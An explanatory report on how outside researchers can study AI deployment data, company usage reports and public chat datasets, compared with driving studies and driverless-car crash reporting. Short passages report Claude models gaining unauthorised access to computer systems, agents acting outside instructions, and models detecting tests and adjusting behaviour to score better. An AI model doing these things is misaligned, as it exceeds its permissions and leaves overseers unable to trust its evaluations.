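# Independent researcher access to real-world deployment data from AI companies

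## What deployment data are and why outsiders cannot see them

Deployment data are the records of an AI system in real use. They include the conversations people have with a chatbot, logs of what an AI agent did on someone's computer, the times and places of use, the warnings that safety software raised, and the files that staff compile when something goes wrong. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), hold these records for the most widely used systems. Independent researcher access means that people outside the company can study the records, or results drawn from them, and publish what they find. Hospitals, carmakers and social media platforms hold comparable records about patients, drivers and users, and researchers have been gaining access to those for longer.

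Nicholas (2024) surveyed the field in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit. He found no major AI company that had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or released meaningful figures on use. Companies have since begun to publish usage reports, with statistics they compile themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations but received only aggregate results.

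### What a company records

An ordinary ChatGPT account produces two kinds of data, content and metadata. Content is the prompts and any files, images, audio or video a person uploads. Metadata is information about a conversation rather than its text. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers both, and the metadata it lists includes IP address, device, browser, country, times of access, features used and feedback on answers. Nicholas adds session identifiers, error logs, refusals, requests for a second answer, and the version of the AI system. Without the version, a researcher cannot tell whether a failure came from a current model or from one the company retired a year ago.

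Safety flags come from classifiers, programs that score an exchange for signs of prohibited use. For software developers who build on its models, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists more varied periods for consumer accounts. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If the safety systems flag a chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, so it can hold a score for five years after deleting the text needed to check it. It keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years.

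AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands, editing files and visiting websites, also produce action logs. An action log lists each use of outside software (a tool call) in order, with its result. It can show events that the agent's closing message to its user leaves out, which may be most of what happened. After an incident, staff compile an incident file containing the relevant logs, a reconstruction of events and the repairs made. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said, on the web page for its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

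Researchers can receive deployment data as individual records, with one entry per conversation or user, or as aggregate counts, shares and group descriptions that contain no individual records.

### Who controls the records

Consumer traffic comes from individuals who use an app under the company's terms. The company decides what to do with these data, within the limits of privacy law and the user's settings. OpenAI reserves the right to use such data for research and to share them with third parties once it has aggregated them or removed identifying information, so the consumer terms leave some room for outside study.

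Business traffic comes from accounts that an employer buys for its staff, and the employer decides how the data are handled. Under the contract for Claude's business plans, the customer is the "Controller", which gives instructions, and Anthropic is only the "Processor", which handles data according to those instructions. The employer can read and export what its employees typed.

The third channel is the API, or application programming interface, through which a developer's software sends requests to the model. A person using a shop's help desk or a hospital's note-taking tool may be generating API traffic without knowing it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for meeting legal duties and enforcing the company's rules. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research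 only if the contract permits it. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and answers in its monitoring logs.

In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began holding prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. It reasoned that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts and is only visible when someone compares them. Customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept, so in September Anthropic announced a system in which the monitoring records can be stored in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, with automated warnings going to the customer's staff. As of November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default, but eligible customers could have zero retention for internal uses until the new system reached them.

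If a bank keeps the only lasting logs of what its AI agents did, researchers cannot get those logs through an access scheme that binds only the AI company.

### What testing from outside cannot show

Anyone with an account can question a model and study its answers. Companies often welcome red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such testing shows what a model can do, but not how often it does it in real use, to whom, or with what result.

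Nicholas illustrates the difference with an episode from 2024, when testers found that leading chatbots gave out wrong voter registration details and directed people to the wrong polling places. Shortly afterwards, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world. Whether that was a good decision depends on how many people were asking Gemini about elections and what answers they were getting, and nobody outside Google had that information. The block may have spared many voters bad information or deprived them of a useful source.

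Some researchers try to make up for the lack of deployment data by having a second AI play the user, which lets them generate as many conversations as they like. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit concerned with technology's effects on people, points out that this method assumes AI can imitate human users accurately, and that checking the assumption would require a large set of real conversations. It also notes that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from normal use and adjust their behaviour to score better. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in normal use.

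Researchers need real logs to answer many questions, but logs alone are enough for fewer of them. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an unpaid sum. Researchers cannot tell from the text alone whether the user is a fraudster or someone embarrassed about chasing a colleague for money. Similarly, a conversation about symptoms does not show whether the person went to a doctor.

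Outsiders can see more of what happens on social media because much of it is public. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules, an example Nicholas also uses, journalists and researchers could raise the alarm and local health officials could respond. Platforms still hide private messages and how their recommendations work, among other things, but outsiders can start with public posts. If a chatbot gave equally dangerous advice, it would do so in a private conversation, and the public would learn of it only if a user came forward, a court case revealed the logs, or the company chose to disclose it.

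Companies have reasons to withhold deployment data. People tell chatbots about medical worries, sexual matters and their employers' secrets. A competitor could use a large store of conversations to train a cheaper imitation, and researchers might find that a product works less well than the company promised. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is refusing access to protect privacy, which is a good reason, or to avoid embarrassment, which is a poor one.

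### Three test questions

The records researchers need depend heavily on what they want to know, which is easy to miss when "access" is discussed in general terms. Three questions illustrate this, and any access arrangement can be judged by how well it would let researchers answer them.

To measure how common a given use or failure is, a researcher needs a count of cases, a total to compare it with, and a sample that represents all the traffic. The researcher does not need anyone's name, and could do without reading any conversations if the counting is sound and someone independent can check it.

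Totals are of little help in studying what happens to users over months. Researchers need to follow the same person from one conversation to the next, ideally with information that chat logs don't contain, such as health or loneliness scores. The Center for Humane Technology argues this using the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. According to court filings in his family's lawsuit, he began using it for homework in late 2024 and came to treat it as a confidant. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral on what caused his death, and one case cannot show how many other users follow a similar course. Its argument about method still holds, because a random sample of single conversations would not show how one person's use changed over time.

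Measuring how often deployed agents act outside their instructions requires action logs, the instructions and permissions each agent had, and the total number of tasks agents carried out. It also requires deciding what counts as acting outside instructions. For example, an agent that deletes a folder of family photographs after being told to free up disk space has arguably done as it was told. Much of agents' work presumably runs through business and API accounts, where the customer controls the data, which makes this the hardest of the three to study from outside. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July show that agents sometimes act outside their instructions, but the rate cannot be calculated without the total number of tasks.

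### Five forms of access

Arrangements for access differ most in how close the researcher comes to the records. From the most distant to the closest:

1. Published totals. The company compiles a usage report and everyone receives the same aggregate output. The company also picks the questions, and readers have to take the answers on trust. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, on such reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."
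2. Questions the holder runs for the researcher. An outsider writes the question, the company applies it to its records and hands back aggregate output. The researcher gains control of what to ask, but cannot open a conversation to see whether the software classified it sensibly.
3. Analysis in a secure environment. The researcher works on a controlled computer system and cannot take the records away. Under the stricter versions, which Nicholas discusses as data clean rooms, the system performs calculations on records that the researcher never sees.
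4. Copies of records. The company hands over files, and the researcher can read them, combine them with other data and test ideas that nobody had at the outset. Once a copy has left, the company can do little beyond enforcing a contract if someone loses or misuses it.
5. A place inside the company. An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access, can look at action logs and incident files soon after the event and ask the engineers what a puzzling entry means.

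Researchers who work more closely with a company do not always see more of its data. An assessor working in the company's offices may have access to only one team's logs, while a published table may cover every user. The usefulness of access also depends heavily on review rights, meaning what the data holder may check, correct or remove before publication. A researcher who has full copies of the data but needs the company's approval to publish could be worse off than one who has a few accurate totals and can publish without approval.

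In data donation, users give their own records to researchers. This requires nothing from the company except, at most, a way for users to export their data. A major advantage is that users consent to sharing their records. However, Nicholas notes that people with the interest and technical skill to donate may not resemble other users.

### Privacy terms and denominators

The usual protection for aggregate output is a minimum group size, which suppresses any result based on too few people or records. If the minimum were 50, a table would leave out a topic that only 12 users had raised. Such rules can still leak a little information. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a table sorts 100 conversations by the user's frustration and reports 70% as low and 29% as medium. The rule hides the "high" row, but anyone can work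 out by subtraction that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organisation. That seems reasonable for frustration, but less so if the hidden row concerned an illness in a small town.

Pseudonymised data use a code in place of a name. "Maria Lopez" becomes "user 4471", and anyone who holds the key can recover her name. The code still links all her conversations, so if one mentions her street and another her employer, a stranger may be able to identify her without the key. Linking a record to the person it concerns after names have been removed is called re-identification. Anonymous data should not allow it at all. "Some Claude users are job hunting" is anonymous because it identifies nobody. Anthropic takes its standard from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings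 together the EU's privacy regulators. The standard requires that no combination of details single out one person, that nobody be able to match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, and that the data not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

This standard conflicts with studying what happens to users over months, which requires linking each person's conversations. Anthropic relies in part on drawing a new random sample for each study, so that nobody can piece together a user's history across releases. It says it would have to reconsider this approach if it ever supported research over time.

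A denominator is the total use by which a researcher divides a count of events to get a rate. Forty dangerous answers in 1,000 medical conversations is an alarming 4%, while forty in 10 million is four per million. The choice of total also matters. If one person deliberately provoked all forty answers, the rate per conversation and the rate per user would give very different impressions of the product, so a company that publishes only one of them chooses which impression readers get.

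## Company usage reports and the public conversations used to check them

In September 2025 OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, co-written by Harvard economist David Deming. The study drew on more than a million conversations, and no human read any of them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes the procedure. Software removed personal information, and AI models sorted the messages into categories. The researchers then ran pre-approved queries in a data clean room, which returned results only for groups of 100 or more users.

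One set of categories describes what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something, such as an email or code, and "expressing" means sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything back. The university's companion page, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the shares as 49%, 40% and 11%. About 30% of consumer use was related to work, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that roughly a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of its 2.6 billion daily messages. The analysis excluded minors, so it doesn't cover users as young as Adam Raine.

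OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly under the name Signals. The latest version, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, and anyone can download monthly shares by type of work activity. It includes the free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. It leaves out OpenAI's coding agent Codex and business accounts, which have a separate release, so OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. The age breakdown covers only people who told ChatGPT their age. OpenAI does not ask about gender, so it guesses from first names and drops any name that is not typically masculine or feminine.

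Anthropic's Economic Index covers a narrower subject, the work people bring to Claude. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares its method with those of OpenAI and Microsoft. All three companies sort conversations using O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and the activities they involve. Anthropic had Claude place about a million conversations in a three-level hierarchy of O*NET tasks. Microsoft had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, match about 200,000 conversations from its Copilot assistant to the nearest work activity, and used the matches to estimate which occupations AI might affect. OpenAI matched conversations using GPT-5 mini and reported the results in broader groups.

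The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index put the United States at 21.6% of Claude use and India at 7.2%, according to The Observer's *AI use is creating a great divide* (2025). Computing and mathematical tasks dominated, although *What ChatGPT Users Want* notes that education, the arts and office work were steadily gaining. Another edition followed in January 2026. Google's ATLAS study examined 15 million interactions across the Gemini apps and APIs, according to TechFinitive's *Here's how we're using AI*. ATLAS therefore includes developer traffic, which OpenAI's figures for individual users omit.

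### What the companies decided alone

Each company decided which accounts to sample, which model to use for classification and what to release. Academic co-authors may have influenced some of these choices at OpenAI. Readers cannot test other choices on the same records because downloads such as the Signals files contain only aggregate output.

How a company categorizes conversations matters as much as which ones it samples. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, points out that recent company reports do not mention erotic or pornographic content. The omission need not be deliberate. OpenAI's list of topics includes "write fiction" and "games and role play" but nothing for sexual material, so an erotic story would presumably be counted under one of those headings, and readers of the published table could not tell it apart from the other conversations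 there.

Deming has since reviewed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google research for his podcast, in *I read the AI usage reports so you*, and finds that the studies agree far more than they differ. He discloses his part in OpenAI's paper and his friendships at all three companies, and says no AI lab has ever paid him. The agreement is some evidence for the findings, since these companies compete and have different customers. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sorted conversations with the same catalogue of paid work. A use the catalogue doesn't cover could be missing from all three sets of results, and the reports would still agree.

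### OpenRouter's study of traffic without text

OpenRouter passes requests from developers and individual users to more than 300 models run by over 60 providers. Its records therefore allow comparisons of use across companies, which no single AI company can make from its own logs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, used these records to study more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

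They worked only with metadata and never saw a prompt or an answer. Each entry gave the time, the model, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the request involved outside tools. They took the user's country from the billing address. The metadata was enough to show that models with freely downloadable weights had reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese models of this type rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

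Metadata cannot show what people were talking about, so the researchers relied on labels. OpenRouter ran an automatic Google classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, taken at random from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier assigned each prompt a subject from a fixed list, based on up to its first 1,000 characters, and the researchers received only the resulting counts. Programming and role-play were especially common. The role-play group includes Google's "Adult" category, so the study counted a use that the AI companies' reports passed over. However, it combined sexual material with fantasy games, so the total does not show how much there was of each.

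Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter representative, which is hard to accept because people who use the ChatGPT app never pass through it, and its customers are presumably people who want to switch between models or find a cheap one. The percentages also depend on what is counted. If 99 people each have a 1,000-token exchange and one programmer has a model read 100,000 tokens of code, programming makes up 1% of requests but about half of all tokens. Signals reports shares of messages, the Economic Index classifies conversations, and OpenRouter measures tokens, so putting their percentages side by side in one chart would be misleading.

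Outsiders also can't easily convert one unit of usage into another. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of ChatGPT's tokens come from a small group of heavy users. Visitors, however, can be counted from outside. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data to track unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. These counts provide an independent check on a company's claims about its web audience, but they don't show what visitors typed.

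### Collections built outside the companies

Researchers who wanted the text of conversations had to find users willing to share it. The WildChat team put chatbots running OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and let anyone use them for free in exchange for their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes the clearer of two consent notices: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Between April 2023 and July 2025, the team gathered about 4.8 million conversations, each with a time, a rough location and a scrambled version of the user's internet address.

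The people who found these chatbots were probably more comfortable with technology than most ChatGPT users, and they knew that strangers might read what they typed. Some will have withheld private information for that reason, while others may have liked that the service did not require an account.

WildChat is a poor source for studying how one person's use changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of WildChat users have a single conversation, and about 99% have fewer than ten. The dataset also can't reliably identify individuals, because it tells users apart by a scrambled IP address, so someone who chats at home and at work could appear as two people.

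In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. They could not release the logs, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat to give others something to check. In WildChat's later months, they found huge spikes of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, which looked like software using the free chatbots as an API. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data from September 2024 onwards, and they advise caution about any result that depends on identifying users.

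The standard public file of WildChat-4.8M contains only about 3.2 million conversations because the team filtered out toxic ones before release, according to Suh and Chang (2026), *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. Anyone who uses this file to check whether companies under-report abuse or sexual content is therefore using data from which much of that content has been removed.

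LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from about 210,000 people, collected from April to August 2023. They used a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models, or put the same question to two and compare the answers. Many visitors presumably came to see which model was better, and people testing a chatbot may well ask it riddles they don't need answered. The collection is also more than three years old, so it contains nothing on agents and covers models that few people would choose now.

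Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for such links. They recovered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They then used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, though automated removal is imperfect.

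Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat's conversations are more natural than WildChat's because people decided to share them only after they had finished talking, and so did not write for an audience. That is a real advantage, but people choose what to share, and they are more likely to share a clever answer than a conversation about debt or a rash. Consistent with this, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of users' messages as toxic in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues present the low figure as a merit of the collection. It may be one for training a model, but it makes ShareChat less useful for measuring harm, because people probably left out some of the toxic conversations. Coverage is also uneven. ChatGPT supplies 72% of the conversations and Claude only 946, too few to say much about Claude's users.

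Data donation gets around some of these problems. Donated histories include dull and old conversations, and researchers can follow one person for months and ask them questions. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, recruited and paid by the company Measure Protocol. They contributed more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, an average of roughly 420 each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* introduces InVivoGPT, a collection of conversations from participants' ordinary use of ChatGPT. InVivoGPT conversations average about twice as many turns (a prompt and its answer) as WildChat conversations.

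For the second of the three test questions, what happens to users over months, data from a few thousand donors is more useful than data from millions of people who each appear once. But donors must agree to let researchers see everything they haven't deleted, and someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis or uses it to cheat at university has good reason to refuse. Payment brings in people who would not volunteer out of interest, but it may attract too many who need the money, and it won't persuade those who would rather keep a secret than take the fee.

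### Comparing the collections

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, combined WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat to measure how often people discuss politics with chatbots. They did so in 3.9% of the 4.3 million conversations, though the share differed greatly between sources. Zu warns that none of the three is a probability sample, in which every user has a known chance of selection, and does not present the figure as an estimate for AI users in general. Combining the datasets does not fix this problem, and because nearly three-quarters of the conversations came from WildChat, the combined figure mostly describes WildChat.

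Suh and Chang tested how much such collections differ. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven public datasets, hid the chatbot's answers and removed marks that could identify the dataset, such as the tags that replace names. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from using only the user's words. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. In a version with three datasets, the user's first message alone allowed 69% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance.

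Suh and Chang tested whether the collections differ only in topic by comparing pairs of samples with the same mix of topics, purposes and styles of follow-up, and the same spread of lengths. The classifier's accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. Two collections can therefore produce almost identical tables of use and still contain noticeably different conversations. The same limitation applies to company reports, which are largely made up of such tables. The experiment covers only English, and it cannot show which collection is closest to ordinary use, or whether any of them is close.

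*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Most were "doing" and most were related to work, whereas OpenAI's 2025 study classified 40% as "doing" and 30% as related to work. The public data cannot show why the results differ. OpenAI may understate work, Australians may use ChatGPT differently from the rest of the world, or WildChat's users may differ from other Australians. OpenAI's definition of work may also be narrower than that of Ma and colleagues, who counted academic and technical activity, including students' essays.

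Public conversations are better for checking methods than for checking totals, because people can read them. Yan and colleagues used software to identify each user's aims and judge whether the chatbot had met them, then checked 100 conversations by hand. The software had identified 85.1% of the aims correctly, and its judgment was right for 92.5% of those, so both steps were right for about 79% of aims.

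Outsiders can also use public data to prepare a study before a company runs it. Academics tried out the categories for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) on 10,000 WildChat conversations. Anthropic then applied them to about 250,000 Claude conversations using its own tool, which summarises each conversation and groups similar summaries.

### The AI Observatory's test of a company method

The AI Observatory, which appeared in August 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to check company reports against independent data. Anka Reuel led it with Shayne Longpre, a recent doctoral graduate of the MIT Media Lab. Guo reports that the team took 24,521 conversations (85,633 turns) from seven existing datasets whose users had consented. The conversations came from about 5,000 people using 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, between 2023 and 2025. The dataset is much smaller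 than WildChat, but it covers far more products and averages about five conversations per person. The team found that company reports tended to miss differences between models, even between models from the same company.

The Observatory's researchers also reportedly applied the method behind Anthropic's Economic Index to their own set of conversations, and it removed about 48% of them as unrelated to work. The removed conversations reportedly contained more harassment and sexual content than those that stayed.

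Suppose a filter removes 480 of 1,000 conversations as non-work. If 24 of the removed conversations and 5 of the remaining 520 contain harassment, the true rate is 2.9%, but the rate in the filtered set is about 1%. The filtered rate would be about a third of the true rate even if every remaining conversation were labelled correctly.

Anthropic built the Economic Index to study work, not to measure harassment. Removing personal conversations from such a study is reasonable, so the Observatory's result is no evidence that Anthropic concealed anything. But the index can mislead when people use it as a picture of AI use in general. The Observer nearly did this in 2025, when it suggested that Claude was probably a good proxy for trends in AI as a whole. By OpenAI's count, about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, so a work index is a poor source on most of what people do with chatbots,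 including much of what might harm them.

The 48% figure can't be applied to Claude. The Observatory's conversations come from volunteers in seven earlier projects, and another mix of datasets would have given another percentage. Claude attracts a lot of programmers, so the same filter might well remove less of its traffic. An outside team's version of Anthropic's method may also separate work from personal life somewhat differently from the original. The finding that the removed conversations contain more harassment and sexual material is more reliable, because it compares two parts of the same collection and it makes sense that people would mostly bring such things to a chatbot outside work. Measuring how much of this material there is on Claude would require Anthropic's unfiltered records.

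## Naturalistic driving studies and driverless-car crash reports

Road-safety researchers can learn about crashes from police reports, but little about the seconds before them and nothing about the uneventful trips that make up nearly all driving. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record months of everyday driving. They can then compare what drivers were doing just before a crash with what they do the rest of the time. In the two American studies described here, public money paid for the work and a university kept the recordings, so researchers did not need a carmaker's permission to use them. With driverless cars, the company that runs the car also holds the record of every trip.

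### Two studies of ordinary driving

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) ran the 100-Car Study in and around Washington, DC. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports that each car carried five video channels and many sensors, all unobtrusive. Drivers received no special instructions, and no experimenter rode along. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sponsored the study together with Virginia Tech, the state's transport department and its research council.

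The study followed 109 main drivers for 12 to 13 months and covered about two million miles. Other people drove the same cars, bringing the total to 241 drivers. When researchers later reviewed the trips to identify who was driving, they found another 166. Anyone studying AI accounts would also have difficulty telling users apart, since a family may share one login.

The researchers counted any physical contact as a crash, including hitting a kerb at more than 35 miles an hour. They also recorded near-crashes, which police records rarely include. About 7% of drivers had no crash, near-crash or lesser incident all year, while the worst 7% had at least three crashes or minor collisions each. A follow-up analysis announced by Virginia Tech (2006) found that people who often did distracting things while driving were more likely to have a crash or near-crash caused by inattention. Drivers were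 also poor at judging when they could safely look away.

The federally funded second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in six states. *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, from the Transportation Research Board, which managed the programme, reports more than 3,500 volunteers. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *Overview* lists about 5.4 million trips, 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video, with 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Staff had to find the crashes in the recordings, and an earlier count was 1,100.

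To supplement what the cars recorded, SHRP 2 staff tested the volunteers' eyesight and mental abilities and asked about their health. They also gathered detailed data on 12,500 miles of road, so a researcher could link a skid to the bend where it happened.

### Working out an odds ratio

By January 2015, the SHRP 2 website had records of over 3,000 crashes and near-crashes and over 15,000 samples of ordinary driving, according to TRB's *Release of Enhanced SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Safety Data Website* (2015). The samples of ordinary driving let researchers estimate how dangerous a habit is. Suppose they watch 100 clips that end in a crash and 1,700 clips of ordinary driving, and note whether the driver was holding a phone. The numbers below are invented.

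| | Phone in hand | No phone in hand | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips before a crash | 20 | 80 | 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 |
| Clips of ordinary driving | 100 | 1,600 | 100 ÷ 1,600 = 0.0625 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.0625, or 4. Because crashes are rare, this means a crash is roughly four times as likely in a minute of driving with a phone in hand as in a minute without one.

From the top row alone, researchers would know only that drivers were holding a phone before a fifth of crashes. That would not suggest danger if drivers also held phones a fifth of the time in ordinary driving. The exact size of the baseline sample hardly matters, provided it is random and large enough. Twice as many ordinary clips would give about 200 with a phone and 3,200 without, and the ratio would still be 4.

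Dingus and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, applied this approach to 905 SHRP 2 crashes that had caused injury or property damage. Using a handheld phone multiplied the odds of a crash by about 3.6 compared with driving while alert, attentive and sober. The figure would have been lower if they had compared phone use with all other driving, including drowsy and drunk driving.

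An odds ratio does not prove that phones cause the extra crashes. People who text at the wheel may take other risks too, which would make phones seem more dangerous than they are. Drivers may also use their phones mainly on quiet roads, which would have the opposite effect.

### How researchers get SHRP 2 data

The volunteers let researchers record inside and outside the car in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. Video of a driver's face identifies the person directly. Location traces are almost as revealing, because they show where someone lives, works or goes to school. VTTI planned early on to sort the records by how easily they could identify someone. It also treated combinations of harmless-looking details as a risk.

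The least sensitive material is on a free website called InSight. After logging on, users can see graphs and detailed entries about drivers, vehicles, trips and crashes. They can also search several datasets at once, for instance to find near-crashes among drivers who did badly on an eyesight test.

A research team needs a data use licence to take data away. TRB's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* explains that an extract of what the website already shows costs little or nothing. A team that wants other data, such as the speed and braking records for every trip through certain junctions, can apply for a custom dataset and pay for the staff time to build it. These licences generally last two years. TRB notes that the team must then return the data to VTTI or destroy them. TRB's *SHRP 2 Safety Data Update* (2016) reports that most licences in the programme's first year were for records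 without identifying information.

Face video and location traces never leave a secure environment. Qualified researchers can work with them there under a stricter licence. They can also pay to run an algorithm on the data and take out only the results. For example, a researcher might use software to measure how long drivers look away from the road, then take out a table of times without the video.

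A Safety Data Oversight Committee governs the programme, and TRB says the aim is to make the data as widely available to researchers as possible. VTTI's plans also called for reviews by ethics boards at Virginia Tech, the researcher's own institution and the National Academies (TRB's parent body). None of these institutions sells cars, so none has a commercial reason to block an unflattering finding. Researchers have since used the data to study transport questions other than safety, which TRB seems not to have expected.

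The website's operators had to temporarily withdraw the forward-facing video and sensor traces of crashes because of a problem caused by open access. Before restoring the data, they rewrote the terms of service to make clear that users may not use software to copy the site's contents in bulk.

The recordings are now more than ten years old. They still show how drivers behave when a phone rings, but they contain little about recent driver-assistance technology. A one-off study of AI users would go out of date much faster.

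### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars already record what happens around them, so the companies that run them do not need a study like SHRP 2. Regulators have concentrated on making these companies report crashes. In California, a company that tests self-driving cars on public roads has had to report every crash involving injury, death or property damage, however small, since 2014.

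NHTSA issued a Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order now names 106 manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a qualifying crash if either kind of system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

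The latest amendment took effect in June 2025, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. The deadline for the most serious crashes used to be one day.

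Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. They once had to report all of these, but now must do so only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit the other vehicle. If a human driver gently bumps a stationary robotaxi, the company need not report it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected more to a change affecting ordinary cars, under which makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash merely because the car needed towing.

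Anyone can download the reports, which NHTSA updates monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds the exact day of each crash and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three of the fields most useful for finding out why a crash happened: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its makers designed it for, and the written account of the crash.

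The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how much it knows about its cars' crashes. Some Level 2 cars transmit crash data to their maker almost immediately. Other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was switched on. NHTSA warns that a maker with good data links may report more crashes than one without them, even if its cars crash no more often.

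Some harms involve no crash. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Companies need not report a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance without touching anything or causing anyone else to, because this does not meet the order's definition of a crash. They need not report near-misses either, although near-crashes outnumber crashes in the SHRP 2 data and reveal many of the same mistakes.

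### Why crash counts need mileage

The federal order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. This omission mattered when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, tried to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and police records of human drivers' crashes.

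The researchers first had to make the two sets of records comparable. They deleted hundreds of duplicates, then removed about a quarter of the remaining incidents because a human was driving, the car was not on a public road, or there had been no actual crash. That left 736 crashes. Human drivers don't call the police over every scrape, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified.

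IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks these down by company. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies together 10. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for the others.

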